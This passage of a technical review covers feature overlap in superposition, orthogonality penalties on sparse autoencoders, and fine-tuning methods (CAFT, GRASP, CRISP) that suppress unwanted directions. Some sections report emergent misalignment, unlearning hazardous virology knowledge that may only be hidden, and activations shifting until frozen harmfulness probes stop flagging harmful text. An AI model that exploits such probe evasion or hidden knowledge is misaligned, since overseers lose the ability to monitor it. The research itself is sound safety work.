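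average error ≤ ½‖A‖² E‖(G − I)z‖² + ½‖A‖² δ² (n − 1)μ.

Here n is the number of features and μ is the mean squared overlap. The first term comes from interference that existed before the edit, and the second comes from the edit.

To make the first term explicit, Miller and colleagues assume that each input has exactly K active features, chosen at random, whose strengths are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². The bound then becomes

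½‖A‖² (n − 1)μ (Kσ² + δ²).

So even with the overlaps fixed, the bound grows with K, the number of features active together. If the edit is as large as a typical feature (δ = σ), it accounts for only 1/21 of the bound at K = 20. At K = 200, the rough estimate from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's work, the bound is almost ten times as large.

The assumption leaves out the correlations between features in real text. It also lets positive and negative strengths cancel on average, but the coefficients an SAE selects are normally positive. Interference from several features can therefore add up, which the simplified formula does not account for.

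### Why almost orthogonal is not enough for a guarantee

The Welch bound, introduced earlier, sets a minimum for μ. With 65,536 features in 2,304 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine is at least 0.02. This looks negligible, but the theorem adds up the spill-over on all 65,535 other features. Substituting the minimum into (n − 1)μ gives

n/m − 1 = 65,536/2,304 − 1 ≈ 27.4.

The squared spill-over is therefore about 27 times the squared edit on average, even in the best possible dictionary. For random directions it is about 28 times, so any large gain from the penalty has to come from breaking up clusters of features that overlap much more than random directions do.

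The guarantee is also weak in absolute terms. The squared distance between two lists of probabilities cannot exceed 2, but if ‖A‖, σ and δ all equal 1 and K = 20, the bound is 288 even for the best dictionary. The bound is informative only when ‖A‖²(Kσ² + δ²) is below about 0.15. In a small numerical example with 12 features in 8 dimensions, Miller and colleagues found that lower overlap reduced the error and that the actual errors were well below the bounds.

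Sparse selection explains why a model can work much better than the theorem suggests. The theorem includes every reading, however small. A decoder that kept only the 20 largest readings would set almost all the false ones to zero. With typical overlaps of 0.02, the squared spill-over on the other 19 active features totals about 0.008 times the squared edit, compared with 27 times for the whole dictionary.

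Selection leaves interference on the features that are really active, and it lets through any false reading large enough to displace a real feature. For example, an edit of strength 200 produces a false reading of 60 on a feature with an overlap of 0.3. A few large overlaps can therefore matter more than the average overlap.

In the modified Gemma, the SAE also selects its 20 features before the edit, so any filtering of the edit's spill-over has to happen in the later layers.

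A classical theorem, which Miller and colleagues restate, shows when overlaps are small enough for a sparse combination of features to be unique. No other combination of at most K features can produce the same activation if

K < ½(1 + 1/μₘₐₓ),

where μₘₐₓ is the largest overlap in the dictionary, ignoring sign. For K = 20, every overlap must be below 0.026. The Welch bound leaves room for this, but only just, because the largest overlap has to be at least 0.0205. Random directions would have a largest overlap of around 0.13, which guarantees uniqueness only up to four active features.

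For K = 200, every overlap would have to be below 0.0025, which is impossible for this many features in 2,304 dimensions. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so selection may still work in practice. But if language models have hundreds of active features per token, making the directions as orthogonal as possible cannot provide this guarantee.

### Swapping names in maths problems

To test edits, Miller and colleagues found 12 SAE features that represent conventionally male first names. They chose 30 GSM8K problems about a man or boy and put each of the 12 names into each problem. Whenever the name's feature was active, they set it to zero and added the feature for one of the other 11 names, which gave 12 × 11 × 30 = 3,960 cases.

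The inserted feature's strength has no obvious correct value, so they tried eight values from 10 to 500 and kept those at which the original name appeared in at most 1% of outputs. From the remaining values, 100 and above, they chose 200. Results at 100, 150 and 300 were similar.

All four models almost always dropped the old name. The new name appeared in 62.2% of outputs without a penalty, and this rate rose with each increase in the penalty, reaching 74.9% at the strongest. Accuracy on the problems stayed about the same, ranging from 60.1% to 65.8% across all penalties and insertion strengths.

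The gain of almost 13 percentage points is the best evidence that the penalty makes edits more effective. But it measures whether the inserted feature works, not whether the edit leaves other features unchanged. The accuracy result is more direct evidence about the other features, and it shows no benefit from the penalty.

Accuracy is also an easy test here because, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge, the name has no causal effect on the answer. Someone who writes a three-page letter to two friends twice a week writes 624 pages a year whatever his name is. A harder test would change a feature that the calculation uses, such as "half", and check whether the answer changes accordingly while everything else stays the same.

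In one example, they replaced "Mike" with a feature that responds to aquariums, and the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer. The edit succeeded in one sense, but it also shows that the later layers don't simply copy an inserted feature into the text. Other features in the context can strongly shape its effect.

### The mixed results on spill-over

Miller and colleagues used two other measures to look for spill-over. ROUGE-L recall compares the text written before and after the swap. It is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in both texts in the same order, divided by the length of the original text. A higher value means less of the text changed. The Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how much the mix of active SAE features changed, so a lower value is better.

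They repeated the test with five animals and five locations:

| Penalty λ | Names: ROUGE-L | Names: divergence | Animals: ROUGE-L | Animals: divergence | Locations: ROUGE-L | Locations: divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 | 0.761 | 0.259 | 0.898 | 0.236 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 | 0.793 | 0.243 | 0.894 | 0.246 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 | 0.797 | 0.229 | 0.871 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 | 0.819 | 0.246 | 0.894 | 0.182 |

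For names, the two middle penalties did worse than no penalty on both measures, although they had reduced the overlaps. The strongest penalty did slightly better than none. The 95% confidence intervals for ROUGE-L overlap (0.766–0.779 with the strongest penalty and 0.756–0.771 with none), while those for the divergence narrowly do not. Overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference, but any improvement in the text is small.

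The results differed for the other concepts. For animals, ROUGE-L improved clearly, but the intervals for the divergence overlap. For locations, the strongest penalty lowered the divergence without improving ROUGE-L. The clearest sign that the penalty reduced damage to the model's reasoning is accuracy on the animal problems, which was 72.5% with the strongest penalty and 62.8% without one.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The 3,960 name cases reuse the same 30 problems and 12 names, so they are far from independent. With only one SAE per penalty strength, the intervals also leave out variation between training runs. The divergence is also hard to interpret, because a model that uses a third fewer features may show a smaller change in its features for that reason alone.

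The edits gave similar results in a second language model, Llama 3.2 1B. On 180 name examples, stronger penalties made the new name appear more often, and the two strongest also removed the old name more reliably than the other two settings. Accuracy looked somewhat lower with the stronger penalties, but the difference was not significant.

Together, the experiments make it fairly likely that the strongest penalty helps with inserting a feature, but they don't show that lower average overlap reliably means less spill-over. The penalty applies equally to every pair of features, regardless of effective interference, so much of its effect may be on pairs that are irrelevant to a particular edit.

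### Penalising only the closest directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, penalised each direction only for its similarity to its closest neighbour. They trained SAEs with 65,536 directions each on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. At each training step, they divided the directions at random into eight groups of 8,192 and found the largest cosine between each direction and any other in its group. The penalty was the average of the squares of these cosines.

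Any given pair lands in the same group about once in eight steps, far more often than in Miller and colleagues' sampling. Shortening a direction also doesn't lower the penalty, because the penalty uses cosines. But it is based on the largest signed cosine, so it doesn't penalize directions that point opposite ways, even though erasure damages those too.

The penalty addresses two ways SAEs misrepresent features. In absorption, a general feature is inactive on some inputs because a more specific one is active instead. A "starts with E" feature might be active on every word that begins with E except "elephant", which has its own entry. In composition, the SAE gives a combination such as "red square" its own entry instead of using "red" and "square". If the "red" and "square" directions are orthogonal and the combined direction lies halfway between them, it has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so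 the penalty discourages it.

With 70 active features per token, the penalty reduced absorption by 65% and composition by 15% compared with ordinary SAEs. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in a standard SAE design, close to that of random directions. Reconstruction was only slightly worse.

This suggests that some of the overlap in ordinary SAEs is an error in the dictionary, not a property of the language model. The same may be true of some of the overlap that Miller and colleagues removed. But if the model stores "December" and "Christmas" along overlapping directions, a penalty that pushes the SAE's entries apart makes the dictionary a less accurate description of the model.

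Korznikov and colleagues did not change the language model. Their results therefore say nothing about whether its own features can be moved apart.

### Penalising overlap throughout a network

The essay *Training for Interpretability* reports a small experiment that applied a penalty to a whole language model during training. The model had about 30 million parameters and was trained on simple children's stories. The penalty discouraged correlations between the activations of different neurons, the individual units of the network.

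At medium strength, the penalty reduced correlations by about 40% but made the neurons about 15% more polysemantic, meaning they responded to a wider mix of unrelated contexts. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by about 1.5 from a baseline of 19.8. Limiting each layer to its most active 10% of neurons worked better. It made the neurons about 30% less polysemantic and raised perplexity by only 0.7, although about 35% of neurons were never active on the validation data.

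The essay calls these results preliminary, and the experiment didn't test overlap between feature directions. Two neurons can have uncorrelated activations while each responds to several features. Shi and colleagues point out that even perfectly orthogonal feature directions can produce polysemantic neurons if the directions don't line up with individual neurons. The experiment is therefore a reason not to use neuron correlations as a measure of feature overlap, but it isn't evidence that separating features makes a model harder to interpret.

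### Two objections from SONI's developers

*SONI* gives two reasons for not using these approaches. It describes SAEs as "post-hoc viewing lenses" that leave the model's geometry unchanged, and it calls custom loss penalties "generally intractable" for language models.

The description of SAEs fits OrtSAE and most other SAEs, but not the one that Miller and colleagues built into Gemma. All information passes through that SAE, so the network's activations at that point are made from the SAE's nearly orthogonal directions. This changes only one layer, and later layers can create new overlaps. The SAE's output also replaces the model's original representation, so anything the SAE fails to capture is lost.

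The objection to custom losses is also too strong. Fine-tuning the penalised SAE took about 8 hours on four GPUs, and adapting Gemma around it took another 16. This was practical because the SAE's directions are explicit weights, which a loss can use directly. The main difficulty is that a language model's own feature directions have to be estimated. SONI needs such an estimate only for its target in order to add its noise.

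Neither Miller and colleagues nor Korznikov and colleagues tried to separate a single target. Their method could be adapted to do so by penalising only

Σ (dₜ · dⱼ)², summed over all j other than the target t.

This takes 65,535 dot products per step, about an eighth of the number in Miller and colleagues' sampled penalty. The geometry is also much more favourable, because a single target can be orthogonal to every other direction and so have no spill-over, even though the average over all features is at least 27 times the squared edit. Reserving a dimension for the target would raise the Welch bound for the rest by less than 0.05%.

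An orthogonality penalty would act directly on the target's overlaps, regardless of which other features were active, so it would avoid the mistake that makes SONI fail. It could still harm correlated features that support each other, and it would separate the target only within the SAE's dictionary.

### Would less overlap make a model more robust?

Overlapping features can make adversarial attacks easier, so Miller and colleagues suggest that orthogonality might also make models more robust, but they did not test this. The evidence so far doesn't show that reducing overlap at a fixed width improves robustness in general.

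The strongest support comes from small networks. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to decide which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. The networks had to compress the evidence into m dimensions and read out k classes. When m equalled k, the classes became orthogonal, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. The networks became easier to attack as k grew with m fixed.

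Both comparisons change something besides overlap. The first gives each class its own dimension, which is impossible in a model with more features than dimensions. The second keeps the width fixed but makes the network distinguish more classes.

A third experiment is closer to selective separation. Stevinson and colleagues held one class direction orthogonal to all the others during training. Attacks that tried to turn one of the other classes into another then left the inputs for the protected class alone. This follows from their formula for the best attack, in which the change to class i's inputs is proportional to

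|wᵢ · (wₖ − wⱼ)|,

where the attack moves the output from class j to class k. If wᵢ is orthogonal to both of the other directions, the result is zero. Attackers no longer gain anything by changing the protected class's inputs, but they can still use the others, so the network as a whole need not be harder to attack.

Results from image classifiers are less encouraging. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and placed a narrow layer before the output. Widening this layer from 2 to 10 dimensions reduced the overlap between class directions, measured by average absolute cosine, from 0.61 to 0.12. The pattern of the attacks then followed the overlaps much less closely. But as Shi and colleagues note, robustness to attacks stayed low and roughly constant. The attacks apparently exploited other weaknesses once overlap was no longer the easiest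 one to exploit.

Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable but have not shown that it is necessary. The studies of adversarial training described earlier don't resolve this, because they disagree on whether such training reduces superposition. Shi and colleagues therefore list general gains in robustness as unestablished.

Attacking Miller and colleagues' four versions of Gemma with the same method would test more directly whether more orthogonal versions are harder to fool. The four have the same width, the same dictionary size and about the same accuracy, but different amounts of overlap. The version with the strongest penalty uses fewer features, which would complicate the comparison.

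## What happens when fine-tuning suppresses a direction instead?

Suppression leaves the other feature directions where they are and trains the network to stop representing or using the target. It doesn't have to determine from the whole activation which features need to move, so it avoids the error that makes SONI fail when several features are active. But a feature that overlaps with the target can lose part of its signal, and the target may still be present inside the network even if it no longer affects the output.

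### What a projection removes

The simplest way to suppress a direction is erasure, also called projection, which replaces each activation h with h − (v · h)v for a target direction v of length 1.

Suppose the target is v = (1, 0) and a companion feature has direction u = (0.3, 0.954), so their overlap is 0.3. The projection turns u into (0, 0.954). Its squared length falls from 1 to 0.91, a loss of 9%. With each active feature at full strength, the readings change as follows:

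| Active features | Target's reading, before → after | Companion's reading, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Target alone | 1 → 0 | 0.3 → 0 |
| Companion alone | 0.3 → 0 | 1 → 0.91 |
| Both | 1.3 → 0 | 1.3 → 0.91 |

The projection removes the target's reading on every input. It also removes the interference between the target and the companion, so the companion's reading is 0.91 whenever it is active, whether or not the target is active too. Later layers could compensate for this constant loss by multiplying the reading by 1.1, but each overlapping feature would need its own correction.

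A slanted projection can remove the target feature and leave one chosen companion unchanged. *Hidden, Not Deleted* (Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri, 2026) shows that any linear map that does this must stretch some vectors by a factor of at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the overlap between the two features. This minimum is 1.05 at an overlap of 0.3 and 1.70 for the far features of the pentagon, whose overlap is −0.81. No such map exists for features in exactly opposite directions.

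In a network with superposition, a linear map cannot suppress one feature and leave all the others unchanged if those others span the whole space. The only linear map that leaves them all unchanged is the identity, which leaves the target feature unchanged too.

### Training a classifier to ignore an artefact

By 2019, computer vision researchers were fine-tuning networks to ignore a chosen direction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) studies image classifiers that rely on accidental cues, or artefacts. For example, some photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, carry a watermark in Chinese characters, which a classifier can use as a shortcut. The paper's remedy, class artifact compensation (ClArC), starts by training a linear classifier to tell activations with the artefact from those without it. The linear classifier's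 weights give the artefact's direction.

*From Hope to Safety* (2023) describes two versions of ClArC. Both add γ(x)v to the activation, where v is the artefact direction and γ(x) depends on the input. The augmentative version sets the component along v to its average on images with the artefact, then fine-tunes the network. The artefact now appears with every class, so it no longer helps predict the class. The projective version sets the component to its average on clean images and needs no fine-tuning.

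Anders and colleagues tested the augmentative version on the VGG-16 network with 100 ImageNet classes. During ten rounds of fine-tuning, they mixed the artefact into the activations half the time, at equal weight with the original activations. On ordinary images, the resulting network was as accurate as a control fine-tuned without the artefact. When they added the artefact direction to every activation, the network was far more accurate than the control for all four artefacts they examined closely.

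That test uses the same vector as the training, so it shows only that the classifier learned not to rely on the vector. To test for reliance on the artefact itself, Anders and colleagues mapped which parts of an image affected the prediction. Jigsaw patterns, image borders and mannequin heads had less effect than before, but the coloured patterns on ocarinas still had some effect, probably because the estimated direction was wrong.

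ClArC resembles SONI in adding a vector during fine-tuning, but it works only if the model responds in the opposite way. Anders and colleagues froze every layer up to the one they modified, so the features could not change direction, and only the later layers learned to ignore the added vector. This would be a failure for SONI, because the features would still overlap.

The projective version assumes that all other concepts are orthogonal to the artefact, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) points out that the projection changes every image, so if the artefact's direction overlaps with a useful feature, accuracy drops on images without the artefact. A cue that misleads the network about one class may also be legitimate evidence for another. And if someone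 fine-tunes the network after applying the projection without freezing the earlier layers, training can move the artefact to a new direction that the projection doesn't remove.

### Projecting out concepts during fine-tuning

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) applies the projection to a language model while it learns a new task. kh4dien, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) developed it for cases where a model learns more from fine-tuning than intended (*Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*). Their main example is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to unrelated questions.

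The method has three steps:

1. Find the unwanted concepts. One option is to fine-tune the model normally, take the difference between its activations before and after, and use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions in which this difference varies most. The other is to use SAE features. In both cases, a person reads the texts that score high or low on each direction and picks out the unwanted ones, such as directions that respond to crime or violence.
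2. Fine-tune the original model on the same data while projecting the chosen directions out of its activations. The projection also applies to the gradients on the backward pass.
3. Remove the projection and use the model normally.

During fine-tuning, the projection removes everything earlier layers write along the chosen directions, so the training signal doesn't reward writing there. Later layers receive no input along those directions, so they can't learn to use them. The model has to learn the task from its other features.

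Once CAFT's projection is removed, whatever the original model represented along those directions is available again, so the concept is not deleted. A companion feature with an overlap of 0.3 also regains its missing 9%, but by then later layers have adapted to activations without that 9%.

With PCA directions, CAFT reduced misaligned answers by a factor of 18 in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 6 in Mistral-Small-24B, and both models could still write insecure code. Training on fewer examples gave a worse trade-off between misalignment and coding, so CAFT's benefit didn't come only from limiting how much the models learned. The directions people selected also worked better than random directions or the largest ones.

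kh4dien and colleagues also tried multiple-choice tasks in which a misleading cue gave the right answer on every training example. They then reversed the cue for the test. In some of these tasks, CAFT raised accuracy from near 0% to near 100%. It failed when the model had to tell a question about subject–verb agreement from one about pronouns, because the researchers found it hard to isolate features for these related grammatical concepts. Here the difficulty came before the projection, since they had no clean direction to project out.

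### What the projection costs the task

The insecure code and the malicious intent behind it appear in the same training examples, so the model's coding score gives some idea of what happens to features active alongside the target. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, compared several methods on a 32-billion-parameter coding model:

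| Method | Misaligned answers | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| CAFT with PCA | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| CAFT with SAE features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 1 epoch | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| Gradient projection, labelled direction, 2 epochs | 3.3% | 93.6% |
| GRASP, 3 epochs | 0.0% | 92.3% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time, so CAFT with PCA kept about 83% of the increase from fine-tuning. The CAFT figures appear to come from the original work, while the others are new runs, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. This may also be why misalignment falls by a factor of 8 here instead of 18.

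Gilligan-Lee and colleagues argue that projecting a direction out of the activations removes too much, because the original model may use that direction for legitimate parts of the task. Their alternative, GRASP, constrains the change in the weights. It first fine-tunes the model normally and finds the largest component of each weight matrix's update, which consists of one input direction and one output direction. It then fine-tunes the original model again, removing that component from every gradient. The model keeps whatever it already represented along those directions, but fine-tuning cannot easily add to it.

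GRASP needs no labels, but it assumes that the unwanted concept dominates the update while the task is spread over many smaller components. If the task were the simpler of the two, GRASP could block it instead.

A second experiment shows the projection's drawback more clearly. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on subtly bad medical advice, which raised the rate of misaligned answers on other topics to 2.7%. They wanted to keep the medical style, scored from 0 to 5, and prevent its spread to other topics.

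Fine-tuning with the identified directions projected out lowered misalignment to 1.3% and raised the medical score from 2.28 to 2.85, which goes against the argument that such projections must harm the task. Projecting them out only when the finished model answered questions, which gave it no chance to adapt, lowered misalignment further, to 0.3%, but cut the medical score to 1.18, and the model engaged with only a third of the medical questions. GRASP lowered misalignment to 0.5% and left the medical score unchanged.

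### Ways around a projection

kh4dien and colleagues warn that the directions they remove may be "leaky", so that the model learns the unwanted concept through other directions. The two rows for a labelled direction in the table above show what this could look like. Misalignment was 0.6% after one epoch and 3.3% after two, and Gilligan-Lee and colleagues attribute the rise to the model finding new directions for the concept. That run projected gradients instead of activations, so it is only indirect evidence about CAFT.

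Another test of CAFT gave weaker results. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used it to reduce the traces that fine-tuning on a narrow topic leaves in a model's activations. Projecting out one direction in the middle layer reduced these traces modestly, but they remained substantial in every model.

The effect of suppressing a direction also depends on the kind of fine-tuning. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews experiments by Drake and Eberstadt, who projected out a direction for a misaligned persona throughout fine-tuning. With low-rank adaptation, this reduced misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while projecting out a random direction reduced it only to 4.4%. When all the weights could change, projecting out the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%. About a third of the misalignment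 therefore remained in the first case and nearly half in the second.

Drake and Eberstadt also tried steering the model away from the persona during training by pushing its activations in the opposite direction. This raised misalignment from about 24% to about 51%, probably because the data still favored the persona, so training strengthened it to offset the steering, and the added strength remained when the steering stopped. A comment on kh4dien and colleagues' post mentions researchers doing the reverse, adding the unwanted vector during training and ending up with less of the trait. A projection removes a direction without adding a push along it that training could offset.

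### CRISP: lowering features on one kind of text

*CRISP* (Ashuach, Arad and colleagues, 2025) changes a model's weights so that it stops activating selected SAE features on a chosen topic. The method uses two sets of text, a target set and a retain set. In the biology test, the target set contains expert-level virology abstracts and the retain set contains general biology.

CRISP first chooses which SAE features to suppress. It counts the tokens on which each feature is active in the target set and in the retain set, and keeps the k features whose target count exceeds their retain count by the most. It then adds up each remaining feature's activations over each set and keeps those whose target total, divided by their retain total, exceeds a threshold.

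It then trains the model by low-rank adaptation with the loss

α × unlearning + β × retention + γ × coherence.

The unlearning term is the average activation of the selected features on target text, plus a weighted term for the average activation of all features. The retention term is the squared distance between the new model's activations and the original's on the retain text. The coherence term measures the same distance at the final layer on a small set of sentences related to the topic, so that the model can still write about it.

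Unlike a projection, the loss can affect the same feature differently in different contexts. For example, a feature can become inactive on virology text but keep its original activation on general biology text. This partly protects features that share inputs with the target, but only where the retain and coherence texts cover them.

Ashuach and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model on multiple-choice questions from WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge on which guessing scores about 25%. They also tested it on ordinary school and college biology, and had another language model rate the fluency of text about related topics on a scale from 0 to 2. RMU, an earlier method, pushes the whole activation on target text towards a random direction.

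| Model | Method | Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Original | 68.3% | 76.8% | 1.24 |
| | RMU | 34.5% | 67.8% | 0.56 |
| | CRISP | 30.9% | 74.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Original | 55.3% | 55.3% | 1.07 |
| | RMU | 27.8% | 48.8% | 0.76 |
| | CRISP | 29.7% | 54.5% | 0.92 |

CRISP reduced accuracy on hazardous knowledge to nearly the level of guessing, while lowering accuracy on ordinary biology by only one to three percentage points. This is a much better trade-off than RMU's, which suggests that suppressing chosen features does less damage than moving the whole activation. There was less to remove in the cybersecurity test, where accuracy fell from 41.0% to 29.4% in Llama and from 33.9% to 27.3% in Gemma. Accuracy on ordinary computer science fell by one point in each model.

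The fluency scores more directly test features that occur with the target, because the prompts cover topics such as infection and genetics. Llama's score fell by 38% and Gemma's by 14%. A model can therefore answer general biology questions almost as well as before but become noticeably worse at writing about subjects near the target.

Some of the selected features were also hard to interpret. Automatic descriptions labelled one of Gemma's features as about flowers and another as about financial crises, but the first was also active on text about viral replication and the second on text about poisoning and terrorism. Suppressing such a feature affects all its meanings wherever they occur in the target text, though the retention loss limits the damage elsewhere.

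### When two concepts use the same feature

*Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examined an earlier method that suppresses SAE features while an image generator runs. When the method removed "dogs in cartoon style", the generator also got worse at "flowers in cartoon style", because the two concepts share some features.

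The problem here is that one feature has two uses, so making the feature directions orthogonal would not solve it. Kim and colleagues' method, SAEParate, trains the SAE to give each combination of subject and style its own pattern of activations. An added loss pulls together the SAE's outputs for images with the same combination and pushes apart those for different combinations, even if they share a subject or a style. Suppressing the features for cartoon dogs then did far less harm to cartoon flowers. SAEParate makes a temporary edit more selective, but it leaves the image generator unchanged, so it doesn't separate anything inside it.

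The damage from suppressing a shared feature also depends on which other features the network can use. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found a "tower" feature in an image classifier that was active on both churches and petrol pumps. He permanently edited the final layer, shrinking each weight according to how much the feature contributes to that weight's input. Accuracy fell on petrol pumps but hardly changed on churches, probably because the classifier could still recognise churches by their steeples and stained glass. Accuracy on chain saws improved slightly, so the tower feature had apparently been lowering that class's score.

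### Is a suppressed feature gone?

A network can stop reporting a feature and still represent it. Samanta and colleagues studied this in an autoencoder with 16 features in four dimensions. It resembles the toy model but has separate weights for encoding and decoding:

h = Ex

x′ = ReLU(Uh + b)

Each feature is active with probability 0.1, so an average of 1.6 features are active on each input, which is above the level at which SONI failed. The target feature, B, appears with at least one other feature on 79% of the inputs that contain it. In the main comparison, B points exactly opposite another feature, A.

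After training the model to reconstruct all 16 features, Samanta and colleagues added a penalty on the square of B's output. They kept the encoder E fixed and let the decoder and biases change. They measured detection by the probability that B's output ranks an input with B above one without it, where 0.5 is guessing. These are averages over 30 models:

| Intervention | Detection of B | Squared error on A |
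|---|---|---|
| None | 0.853 | 0.0203 |
| Project out B's direction | 0.499 | 0.0457 |
| Train B's output to stay low | 0.504 | 0.0203 |
| Then restore B's old bias | 0.820 | 0.0203 |

Projection suppressed B but more than doubled the error on A, because the two share an axis. Training B's output to stay low suppressed it just as well without affecting A. But restoring B's original bias, a single number, brought back most of the detection, because the decoder still responded to B and the new bias had only kept that response below the ReLU's threshold.

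The recovery was incomplete. In a larger set of 100 models, the restored output detected B in 35.5% of the inputs that contained it, at a false alarm rate of about 1%. Part of the loss is unavoidable, because a hidden axis shared by opposite features holds only the difference between their strengths. An input with A at 0.3 and no B has the same value on that axis as one with A at 0.6 and B at 0.3.

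A larger output is not enough to show recovery either. When Samanta and colleagues replaced B's ReLU with an absolute value, the output rose, but detection fell to 0.159, far below chance, because the output was now responding to A. In models with GELU, a smooth activation function, suppression shrank B's output to about a twentieth of its original size, but detection stayed at 0.851, so the output was still as informative as before.

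Opposite pairs like this one can also form during ordinary training. Among 240 models in which A and B occurred independently, 5% learned nearly opposite directions for them. When A and B occurred together as rarely as the setup allowed, 48% did. The setup also changed how often each feature appeared, so reduced co-activation may not be the only cause of the increase.

### Why the other features can weaken the target

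Everything changes when the encoder can train too. In the models with opposite features, training the encoder at the same rate as the decoder shrank B's vector from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the old bias no longer helped. To find the cause, Samanta and colleagues started from models with a suppressed B output, released the encoder and trained different parts of the loss:

| Further training | Length of B's vector | Linear probe | Tree-based probe |
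|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2000 | 0.867 | 0.931 |
| Other 15 outputs, B present in inputs | 0.0025 | 0.508 | 0.718 |
| Other 15 outputs, B always absent | 0.2000 | 0.702 | 0.927 |
| B's output only | 0.1756 | 0.882 | 0.944 |

A probe is a separate classifier that tries to detect B from the hidden activation. In the second row, B's vector almost vanished even though the loss did not include B's own output. The vector kept its full length when B never appeared in the inputs, so B's interference with the other 15 features must have caused it to shrink.

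Samanta and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. If B is independent of the other features and the way it affects their outputs stays fixed, their loss is

L(w) = L(0) + (σ²/n) wᵀHw,

where w is B's vector in the encoder, σ² is the variance of B's strength, n is the number of features and H measures how strongly the other outputs respond to movement in each direction. The second term has the same form as the extra loss from SONI's noise. For the other outputs, an independent feature acts like noise along its direction, and gradient descent lowers the loss by shortening the vector. Ordinarily, the need to reconstruct B keeps the vector long. Once training no longer rewards that, B can undergo norm collapse without any injected noise.

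Even then, B had not disappeared completely. The linear probe performed close to chance, but a more flexible decision-tree probe still scored 0.718. The remaining signal was fragile, since adding noise equal to 10% of the original activation size lowered the tree probe's score to 0.506.

The drop in multiple-choice accuracy after CRISP shows that the model no longer gives the hazardous answers under ordinary questioning. CRISP also trains the model to lower the activations of selected SAE features, but an SAE sets weak activations to zero. Once a feature reaches zero, its term in the unlearning loss has no further effect on training, even if a weaker signal remains below the threshold. CRISP may therefore have removed the knowledge or only hidden it, and we can't determine which from its accuracy scores. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that information may persist elsewhere in the model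 and that they haven't shown that the model resists attempts to extract it.

Samanta and colleagues do not claim that language models behave like their autoencoders. Restoring the bias also requires a copy saved before suppression, so someone with only the finished model couldn't carry out this attack. The largest difference between the autoencoders and language models may be that the autoencoders' features are independent. In text, virology appears alongside other biology, and a virology feature can help the model predict nearby words. Training on those words might therefore preserve the suppressed feature.

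## How can separation be checked in a real network?

Researchers can read a toy model's feature directions from its weights, but they have to estimate those of a language model, and fine-tuning can change these directions. An estimate made before fine-tuning may miss an overlap that still exists, or make a feature that has moved seem to have disappeared. Even an accurate estimate doesn't show whether the overlap affects the network's output, so researchers also have to change activations and measure how the output changes.

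### Probes fitted before fine-tuning

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two further-trained versions of each. A linear probe reads an activation along one learned vector. In the further-trained versions, the direction from the average activation on safe prompts to the average on unsafe ones had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probability that a probe ranked an unsafe prompt above a safe one changed by at most 0.027 on the main test set.

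An old probe that still works is weak evidence that a feature's direction has stayed in place. If the feature turns by 30 degrees, its signal along the old direction shrinks only to 87%, so the probe can still work. Erasing the old direction, however, would leave 25% of the feature's reading along the new one. Measurements of overlap can be even further off, because a companion feature exactly orthogonal to the old direction could have an overlap of 0.5 with the new one.

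Some rotation is also normal. Tsatsos found that in the models trained on another model's outputs, 38 control directions built from labels unrelated to safety turned by similar amounts. Target drift after SONI would be hard to interpret without such a comparison.

Further training can also make a probe useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) reports that probes fitted to a model still in training fell to nearly chance accuracy within 1,500 more steps. The information was still there, since a linear map with a constant offset, fitted to pairs of old and new activations without labels, restored the probes in all nine cases. Rotation alone accounted for only about half of the change. In a separate experiment, Dingeto trained activations to match their own reconstructions, and even newly fitted probes lost accuracy. Fitting a new probe therefore helps distinguish a feature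 that has moved from one that a linear probe can no longer find.

The risk is probably greatest when fine-tuning uses the probe in its loss. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), probes refitted during such training rotated by up to about 90 degrees. A frozen probe stopped flagging harmful text because the activations had shifted across its boundary, even though harmful and harmless text remained separable. SONI uses a different loss, but it also trains against a fixed vector.

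Separation needs to be checked at more than one layer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) describes fine-tuning against one probe direction per layer to remove signs of memorised text. In Mistral-7B, probe accuracy fell to 0.50 at one depth but was still 0.88 at another.

### SAEs fitted before fine-tuning

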